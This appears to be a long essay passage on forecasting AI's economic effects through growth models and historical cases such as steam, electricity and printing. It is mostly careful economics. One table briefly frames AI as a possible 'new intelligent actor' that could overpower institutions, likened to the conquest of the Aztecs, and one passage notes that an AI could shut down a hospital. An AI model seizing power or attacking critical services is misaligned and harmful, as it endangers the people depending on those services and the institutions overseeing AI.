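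The main data series in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. The paper shows twenty simulated histories with the same starting point. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000. When Roodman starts the model from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

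The model gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69 that output will never become infinite. Roodman's calculation includes uncertainty about the numbers in the equation and about future shocks, but assumes that the economy follows this equation.

### How output becomes infinite on paper

Without the random shocks, the main idea can be written as

d*Y*/d*t* = *a* *Y*^(1+*b*)

where *Y* is output, *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are constants. Dividing both sides by *Y* shows that the growth rate is *a* *Y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, so output never becomes infinite. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises with output. Kremer's proportional rule, applied to population, corresponds to *b* = 1. Roodman estimates *b* at 0.55 for world output.

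Solving the equation from a starting level *Y*₀ gives

*Y* = (*Y*₀^(−*b*) − *a* *b* *t*)^(−1/*b*)

As time passes, the quantity in brackets shrinks. It reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, at

*t** = 1 ÷ (*a* *b* *Y*₀^*b*)

Because *a* *Y*₀^*b* is the starting growth rate, *t** also equals 1/(*b* × starting growth rate). With *b* = 0.55 and a starting growth rate of 3 per cent, output becomes infinite after about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13, the third 9 and the fourth 6. Each takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 61 years.

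No real economy could follow this curve to the end. On the last day, output would first have to double in under eight hours, then double again in about five. People could not build factories or grow crops that fast, and the Earth has limited material and energy. The equation omits these constraints because they hardly affected past growth rates. Since output can't be infinite, the equation must stop working before *t**, but we can't infer from this how long before.

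Roodman thinks the projection may indicate where the economy is heading. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on, such as natural resources. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries.

The date is also doubtful because recent growth has been slower than the curve implies. A smooth curve with *b* = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Putting that rate into the formula moves the date to about 2068.

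An earlier projection of this kind failed for a similar reason. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same type of equation to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel disputes the idea that economic growth has followed one long acceleration. He argues that estimates of ancient output are largely guesswork, that the industrial revolution may have been a single break, and that growth in leading economies has not accelerated for over a century.

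Roodman's data show how serious the first problem is. He calculated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by 400 dollars each, the level the economic historian Angus Maddison used for bare subsistence. Most people stayed close to subsistence until 1800, so the early output series is mostly a population series. McEvedy and Jones, whose work is one of the standard sources for historical population, write of their own estimates, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted in Roodman). A smooth curve through such numbers may partly reflect the assumptions historians used to fill the gaps.

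Roodman's own tests partly support the second objection. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of its simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the data from before those dates. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century had broken with the past. The four most recent values, all since 1990, were surprisingly low.

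Productivity data from some richer economies also look more like a series of breaks. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that total factor productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. The yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find the same pattern across countries and periods, and report that professional forecasts fit it too.

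These papers measure productivity, while Kremer and Roodman also count the effect of a growing population. So they don't contradict the claim that total output accelerated over thousands of years, but they make it harder to believe that each increase in productivity automatically makes the next one larger.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that the post mainly tested whether *b* equals 1. Any value above zero still produces infinite output if the equation holds, so rejecting 1 does not settle the main question. His objection is a good answer to the statistical test but does not address the poor quality of the ancient data. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and says he is far from confident.

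If growth has sped up only in rare breaks, people can't expect another acceleration just by extending a curve. They need a reason to think AI would cause one. But Philippon's three breaks happened within 300 years, so his account hardly rules out a fourth.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's feedback loop depended on greater output leading to more people. In the industrial era, this link weakened and then reversed in much of the world. People became richer and had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Extra output went mainly into higher living standards rather than into a larger population that could produce more ideas.

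In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses the changing link between output and population to reconcile two seemingly conflicting facts: growth in world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Labour, capital and technology could reinforce one another's growth as long as greater output led to a larger population. Once it no longer did, growth could continue without accelerating.

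It is less clear why growth has been so steady. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth there fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. If population growth drove steady growth, as some economists think, one might expect growth in output per person to have slowed too. Roodman points out that standard models produce constant growth only when economists assume that something in them grows at a constant rate. He therefore thinks the steady growth of the past two centuries could be temporary, but it could give way to slower growth as easily as to faster growth.

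AI could restore the missing link if it could do the work of researchers. A richer economy could build more computers and run more of the digital scientists that Karnofsky describes, and their ideas could make the economy richer still. Unlike a couple deciding whether to have another child, a company has a direct reason to add AI researchers if it expects to profit from them.

Unlike Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve, this argument would give AI a specific role in any new acceleration. But the loop would be weak if research and production were still held back by tasks that only people could do, since the number of people would not grow with output. The historical record shows that a loop through population probably existed, but economists have to rely on models of automation to judge how strong a loop through computers would be.

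### What 8,200 more years of growth would mean

Even ordinary growth can't continue for very long by the standards of human history. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, asks what would happen if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years. Output would double about 234 times. The result is

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times present output. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's entire world economy.

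Some readers replied that economic value can grow without using more material. A better song can use the same instruments, and, as MacAskill notes, the American economy grew by about 50 per cent over twenty years without using more energy. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answers that creativity can't sustain growth on this scale. If the economy of the distant future supported a trillion trillion people, each would still have to be more than 10^56 times as well off as the average person today, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

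Comparisons of output become unreliable over such long periods. MacAskill imagines someone who wants dodo meat above everything else and so considers some people in the past far richer than anyone alive today. Energy use is easier to compare. If it grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would rise about tenfold each century, and people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years. Greater efficiency could delay this, but energy use still couldn't grow forever.

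Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* responds to a common question about why anyone should worry about a limit thousands of years away. It suggests viewing history as an observer billions of years old would. To that observer, a few thousand years of growth at today's rate would be a brief episode between much longer periods of slower change. This is good evidence that the present period is unusual, and it doesn't depend on the ancient data that Garfinkel criticises.

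The calculation doesn't show how the episode will end. Growth could slow gradually as populations shrink and ideas become harder to find, and MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the leading economies is already slowing. A disaster could also end it. If AI pushed growth up to 30 per cent a year, output would reach the same multiple of 3 × 10^70 in about 620 years, so faster growth would have to end sooner. The calculation is also consistent with the present phase lasting well beyond 2100. If it were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of its ending in a given century, including by slowdown or disaster, would be about 1.2 per cent.

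MacAskill nevertheless considers fast growth the strongest argument for the view he rejects. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to reach an invention that determines the long-run future. He reasons that if there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, people today should assign a probability of at least 10 per cent to living in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that probability equally among the hundred centuries gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. Evidence about AI would then need a Bayes factor of about 1,000 to bring this century to even odds. But if growth is still fast in 2300, people living then could make the same argument about their own century.

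## What earlier technologies did to economies and institutions

World output figures show that growth has changed pace over the millennia, but not how long any one invention took to have a significant effect or who gained from it. Steam, electricity, computing and printing are better evidence on those points, because historians know roughly when each appeared and can trace its spread through mills, offices and homes.

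### Steam power

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1830, British water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines, and the engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker.

His method, growth accounting, multiplies the growth of an input by that input's share of national income. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year, but the income from steam engines was only 1.2 per cent of output. The increase in steam power therefore contributed 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The falling cost of running the engines added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26.

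| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

From 1830 to 1910, these contributions compound to about 22 per cent. Steam was slow to matter partly because early engines wasted coal. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to do what his did with 12.5, and high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed only 5. But high pressure required better boilers, which textile mills could not buy at a worthwhile price until the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

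Crafts did not count spillovers, benefits nobody paid for, such as the advantages factories gained from crowding together in cities. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been much larger afterwards, so his figures for the later period are probably too low.

Gains on single tasks were much larger. ‘Mechanization Takes Command’, a study of nineteenth-century American manufacturing by Atack, Margo and Rhode, finds that replacing hand methods with machine methods cut the time needed for production tasks by 85 per cent. Both results can be true, because a large saving on some tasks adds little to national growth while those tasks are a small part of the economy, and because machine methods involved much more than steam.

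Crafts considers it a mistake to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam, though people often use the steam engine as shorthand for the industrial revolution. In their book *Economic Transformations*, the economist Richard Lipsey and two co-authors also deny that general-purpose technologies drove the industrial revolution.

### Electricity in factories

Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity in 1882, and factories probably first used electric motors a year later. David (1990) points out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that by 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. The table uses data from Devine (1983), *From Shafts to Wires*.

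| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in factory output per hour over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electric motors supplied half of factory power before output per hour began to grow faster. The delay came from how factories distributed power. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a single breakdown could stop an entire floor.

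At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with a smaller motor and a shorter shaft. According to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted the most expensive of several bids for such a system in 1893, which promised less dirt and a lower risk of fire. Finally, owners gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Buildings could then be lighter and only one storey high, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work.

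Most owners had good reason to wait. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), explains that it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked well. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, one industry at a time.

Expensive labour contributed to the boom, as did redesign. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, after three decades below 1 per cent. It accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong new reason to use workers'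 time well. The often-cited forty-year delay for electricity therefore partly reflects the history of American immigration, and it might have been longer or shorter elsewhere.

Workers did not share equally in the gains. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified became more productive than those that did not, and their average wages rose. But the rewards for skill increased, and the share of output paid to workers fell.

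### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics", an observation now known as the Solow paradox. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why economists expected so much so soon. By his figures, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period. Statisticians' adjustments for the improving quality of computers account for perhaps 0.2 of those points, but the remainder still exceeds steam's largest contribution.

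Productivity growth surged in the late 1990s. Output per hour grew 2.43 per cent a year between 1996 and 2001, and computing and telecommunications contributed 1.79 percentage points of that. But Syverson (2022) noted in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that official figures understate productivity growth in a new technology's early years and overstate it later, because they leave out most of the value of the work done to adopt it. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The company buys new software and assigns ten employees to redesign the work, so output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the redesign is as much an investment as a new machine. The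 next year all 100 employees work in production again and make 120 units, and measured productivity jumps by a third. On a graph, the error in measured growth dips and then rises like a J.

A working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimates that true American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by about 0.3 per cent a year. Labour productivity growth fell much further, from about 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before 2005 to about 1.3 per cent in the decade after. The hidden investment behind this gap could therefore account for only a small part of the slowdown, and for none of it if the gap had been widening just as fast before 2004.

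The J-curve is an easy explanation for any disappointing figures about AI, because a technology that will never raise productivity can look like one still at the bottom of the J. To tell them apart, economists would have to measure what companies spend on training and redesign, and check whether output later rises where they spent most.

### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and over the next half-century the price of books fell by roughly two thirds. National output figures show almost no effect, so the economist Jeremiah Dittmar looked at cities instead. He found that cities with a press in the fifteenth century grew about 60 per cent faster in the sixteenth than otherwise similar cities without one.

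Printers may have chosen cities that were going to prosper anyway. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz to predict which cities had presses, because the first printers learned the trade there and many set up shop nearby. The economist Jared Rubin used the same method to study religion. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The method isn't perfect, because cities near Mainz were also near the busy trade routes of the Rhine, but Rubin's result gives statistical support to the usual view that printing helped the Reformation spread.

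Institutions took much longer to adapt to the printing press. The papacy issued its first general list of forbidden books in 1559, England let its system of licensing books before publication lapse in 1695, and Parliament passed the first copyright statute in 1710, about 260 years after the press was invented.

### Whether technologies now spread faster

The delays seem to be getting shorter, but this depends on where one starts counting. Large gains came about 80 years after Watt's patent, 40 years after the first power stations and 25 years after the microprocessor. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's working steam engine of 1712 would make the first delay nearly 140 years, and counting from the electronic computers of the 1940s would make the last one about 50. The starting point for AI is even more ambiguous. In 2026 it is four years old counting from ChatGPT, and almost seventy counting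 from the first machines that learned with artificial neurons.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn have better evidence, from 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, was 45 years. Newer technologies arrived sooner, with the average lag falling from more than a century for steamships to less than a decade for the internet.

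These averages may overstate the improvement because the data end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 could not show a lag of more than thirty years, and countries it had not yet reached would be left out of its average. This probably does not explain all of the difference between a century and a decade.

A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used, as when the only telephone is in the capital. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. AI could therefore reach almost every country within months and still take decades to change how most of them work.

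### Wages during the industrial revolution

Economic growth did not immediately make British workers much better off. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the first half of the nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

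Allen argues that the new machines greatly increased the demand for capital, which owners financed mainly from profits. Profits took a growing share of income until enough capital had accumulated, and then wages caught up. The size of the gap is disputed. Allen used Charles Feinstein's wage series, but Gregory Clark's shows workers gaining considerably more in the early nineteenth century.

The timing also limits what this episode shows about general-purpose technologies. Steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830, so it can hardly have been the main cause of a pause that was largely over by 1840. Other machines did harm particular groups of workers. Handloom weavers' earnings, for example, fell by more than half between 1805 and 1830 as power looms spread and too many people competed for the remaining work.

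The laws and institutions now associated with industrial society came later still. Parliament's first effective factory law, in 1833, barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided inspectors to enforce the rule. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Parliament had banned unions around 1800, lifted the ban in 1824, and gave unions secure legal status only in 1871. Many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867, nearly all men did in 1918, and women gained it on equal terms in 1928. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883. Britain followed in 1911, which was 142 years after Watt's patent. Industry was not the only cause of these reforms, and the First World War was a major cause of the wider franchise in 1918.

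In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that political struggle was essential to spreading the gains from new technology. They think technology raises wages only if it creates new tasks for people and workers have enough power to claim a share. Early mills mostly replaced skilled workers and disciplined the rest. In their account, conditions improved when railways and new industries increased the demand for labour and when unions and voters forced the elite to make concessions. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* similarly treats the policy response as crucial to limiting the harm that earlier technologies did.

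The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey has long argued that pay rose because employers competed for increasingly productive workers, and that unions and regulation contributed little. The dates partly support her. Within a few decades of 1840, real wages were growing faster than output per worker, while most working men still had no vote and unions had few legal protections. Politics still affected what those wages could buy, because bread became cheaper after Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Rising pay did not by itself take children out of the mills or support people too old to work. Acemoglu and Johnson's case is therefore stronger for working hours, safety and support in old age than for wages.

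### Choosing what to compare AI with

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, thinks AI is already beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Such technologies typically transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly. He also thinks AI could become a revolutionary technology, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its closest parallels, if it eventually replaced human labour in most domains.

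Which of his two categories AI belongs in depends on what future AI systems are like, so more research on dynamos can't settle the question. None of the four precedents here came close to meeting his condition. Electric motors, for example, mostly replaced steam engines, and people still had to decide what the factory should make.

Better methods of discovery may be another route into the second category. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead thought the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the method of invention. If he was right, the industrial revolution was so large because people became better at discovering things, and steam was one of the results. That would fit Karnofsky's suggestion that AI could match the industrial revolution by speeding up research alone.

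Forecasters call this difficulty the reference-class problem. To estimate something from past cases, they first have to decide which cases count as similar, and estimates from the same history vary widely with that choice.

| AI is most like | Past cases | Time until large effects | Lesson for institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Electric motors, computers | Decades | Existing bodies can adapt, one law at a time |
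| A production revolution | Farming, industry | Generations or longer | Societies need new institutions, and many workers may wait a long time for their share |
| A new intelligent actor | Encounters between human species, or between societies | Anything from two years to several thousand | Relative power may matter more than law |

The third row is the weakest evidence. Hernán Cortés and his local allies overthrew the Aztec empire in about two years, while Neanderthals survived for a few thousand years after modern humans first reached Europe. In both cases, people with similar needs were competing for the same land. Nobody had designed either side, whereas companies design and train AI systems. These cases show that existing institutions offer little protection against a much stronger newcomer, but they are no basis for estimating how fast or when AI might transform society.

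Even the first row is less certain than it looks. David and Wright complain that economists have listed so many general-purpose technologies that they may not all have been separate revolutions. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb observe that research has concentrated on what these technologies have in common, although each offers something different. Steam supplied power, for instance, and the internet made communication easier.

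According to RAND, an American research organisation, people are already using analogies for AI to justify proposals for governing it. Someone who compares AI with electricity will tend to favour regulating its uses, while someone who compares it with nuclear weapons may want to control who can build it.

A safer way to use history is to ask why something happened and whether the same cause is present now. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners would not scrap good buildings. A new software company has nothing comparable to replace, so it should face little of this delay, but a hospital with thirty years of records in an old computer system is in much the same position as those owners. Looking at causes gives different forecasts for different parts of the economy, which seems more realistic than one date for everything.

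Extrapolating from past trends works only while the causes behind them still operate. The historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, describes the industrial revolution as a phase transition "in which the old parameters no longer hold". Someone in 1750 who had carefully studied a thousand years of agrarian growth would have predicted the next century badly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) raises the same possibility for AI. If AI follows the path of electricity or computing, regulation can gradually catch up, but a true singularity could quickly make familiar trends and methods of governing obsolete.

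In *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, a 2026 Cybernews article, Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford goes further, arguing that comparisons with the printing press, the industrial revolution and the internet give people a false sense of security, because AI differs in speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and accountability. Her point about accountability is the hardest to rebut with historical examples, because none of the earlier machines did anything comparable to the attack on Hugging Face. Her point about speed is less clear-cut, since technologies that arrived quickly have often been slow to come into use. If the past is no guide, the good outcomes of earlier technologies offer little reassurance about AI, but the past also can't show that AI will turn out worse.

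The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes a scenario in which AI brings about, within one lifetime, the kind of structural change that historians usually trace over centuries. Such a change would be as large as industrialisation but faster. Britain took more than a century to move from its first factory laws to national insurance, while a society in this scenario might have thirty years to make comparable reforms.

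Others find history reassuring. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. The commentary's full title adds that technology makes lives better, not worse. *What History Tells Us About the Accelerating AI Revolution* (2020), a blog post on the work of the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, also presents anxiety about machines as part of a long pattern.

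Over a century or more, the optimists are right about every technology discussed here, but some fears of machines were justified. Handloom weavers correctly expected power looms to ruin their trade. On Allen's figures, real wages rose by about 12 per cent over the lifetime of someone born in 1780 who lived to sixty.

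## Whether automation would make growth explode

In a paper he first circulated in 2024, Daron Acemoglu used arithmetic much like Crafts's for steam to estimate that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. Suppose that typing letters accounts for 2 per cent of all costs in an economy, and new software makes each letter a quarter cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.5 per cent fewer resources. If people put those resources to use elsewhere, output rises by about 0.5 per cent. Adding up all the affected tasks gives

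gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

where each task counts in proportion to its cost. The theorem assumes that market prices reflect what resources are worth in other uses, and that the changes are too small to alter the shares much.

| Acemoglu's inputs | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, weighted by wages | 20% |
| Part of these that companies could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
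| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | about 53% |

The first two inputs imply that AI affects 4.6 per cent of tasks, and the other two give an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Output grows slightly more, because companies also invest in new equipment. Acemoglu then lowers the total to 0.53 per cent, because the savings come from studies of tasks that are easy to learn, such as routine writing and customer service.

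Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate disagreements about them can produce very different results. Doubling the first three inputs raises the gain eightfold, to about half a percentage point a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure. The share of tasks that companies can profitably automate is probably the least stable input, because it depends on the price of AI, which MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate is falling fast.

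*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out AI's effect on research and development. If AI let more fields use computing power to make discoveries, that alone could double productivity growth. The estimate covers only savings on existing tasks, so someone who expects AI to do science could accept all four inputs and still reject the total as a forecast.

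### A half-automated economy

Hulten's theorem is a poor guide once AI takes over a large part of the economy, because the shares it relies on change. Economists then need to know how easily one task can substitute for another, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, so having plenty of one does little to relieve a shortage of another. For example, a factory with unlimited tyres still can't build more cars than it has engines.

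Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks with σ = 0.5. Total output is then

*Y* = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*Y*ᵢ over all tasks)

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of task *i*. If workers spread themselves evenly and each task gets *L* units of labour, total output is *L*. Now suppose AI makes a share *f* of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks, 1/*Y*ᵢ is zero. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, which now get *L*/(1−*f*) units of labour each. The average of 1/*Y*ᵢ becomes (1−*f*) × (1−*f*)/*L*, so

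*Y* = *L* ÷ (1−*f*)²

If the displaced workers can't move, the remaining tasks get no extra labour, and output rises only by a factor of 1/(1−*f*).

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output if workers move | Rise in output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100-fold |

If machines could do half of everything people do, in unlimited quantities, this economy would become only four times as rich. If the change took thirty years, growth would be a little under 5 per cent a year. The last tasks to be automated matter far more than the first. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies output by another hundred, as much as automating the first 90 per cent, and at full automation nothing in the formula limits output.

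The results also depend heavily on σ. With σ = 0.3, automating nine tenths of the tasks would raise output 27-fold instead of 100-fold, even if workers could move.

### Why 150 years of automation left growth steady

Kremer, who linked population to ideas, also built a well-known model of this kind. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Economists now often call tasks that hold back everything else "weak links".

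*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses weak links to explain why so much past automation did not speed up growth. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with farming. Spending shifts towards things that are essential but hard to improve, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Automation therefore keeps reducing the economic importance of the tasks it has already taken over.

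In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year. Output then grows at a steady rate for ever, and workers still receive about two thirds of income even when almost no tasks are left for them. With σ = 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year would produce growth of about 2 per cent, close to the historical American rate, so on this account continuous automation produces ordinary growth.

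Charles Jones has since applied the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, and thinks it may well raise growth eventually. He also warns that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner. An attacker needs to break only one link, so an AI that could do little to raise a hospital's output might still shut the hospital down.

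*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much output would rise if AI did certain work with infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so infinite productivity in software would add about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all the work that someone could do remotely with a computer at a third of output, and use σ = 0.3 for it. The formula then gives a gain of about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same figure from Jones's published article.

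That estimate holds everything else fixed and assumes that displaced workers don't take other jobs. If all of them moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 per cent on otherwise similar assumptions. Many accountants would do poorly as electricians, so the gain in the first few years might lie between the two estimates. Raising σ to 0.75 would have a larger effect, more than tripling output even if nobody changed jobs.

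### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti also use past automation to simulate the future. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened.

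The researchers asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far companies had automated them in each year. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' estimated advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In the two main simulations, machines gradually take over nearly all tasks, but people always keep a shrinking set of them. One simulation continues the trend in private business, and the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

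| | Past trend continues | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | Growth levels off at 19% a year, in the very distant future | Infinite income by about 2060 |

In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above the current trend. The fast case is much closer to what Karnofsky and MacAskill expect, but it reaches infinite income, which, as with Roodman's curve, can only mean that the equations stop applying.

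Even in the fast case, machines at first take over only about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which will seem slow to someone who thinks AI could learn most office work by 2030. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, based on earlier automation than Jones is willing to consider. The post gives a figure of 13 per cent for the fast case in 2040, while the March draft gives 9.6 per cent. Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary, and a change of that size between versions suggests that the exact dates should be treated with caution.

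### The case for explosive growth

In most models of growth, investment alone can't keep an economy growing, because each extra machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same. If machines supply a third of output and people supply the rest, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 per cent. But if AI and robots can replace the people, doubling the machines doubles output. Investing the extra output in more machines then raises output again.

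Davidson finds that a wide range of growth models, including those designed to explain steady growth, typically predict explosive growth once capital can do the work of labour. He adds that even people who distrust these models shouldn't rule out explosive growth, because 120 years of steady growth are not enough evidence that growth will never speed up again. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

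How fast would the loop between machines and output turn? Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20 per cent of output, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that a unit of capital initially supports 0.4 units of output a year. If machines did all the work under those conditions, growth would be

0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03

or 3 per cent a year. To reach 30 per cent, people would have to reinvest almost 88 per cent of output, or output per unit of capital would have to rise more than fourfold. Full automation thus doesn't guarantee an immediate explosion. An AI worker that cost very little to build could raise output per unit of capital at once. Otherwise the machines would have to keep improving, and at 10 per cent a year they would need about fifteen years.

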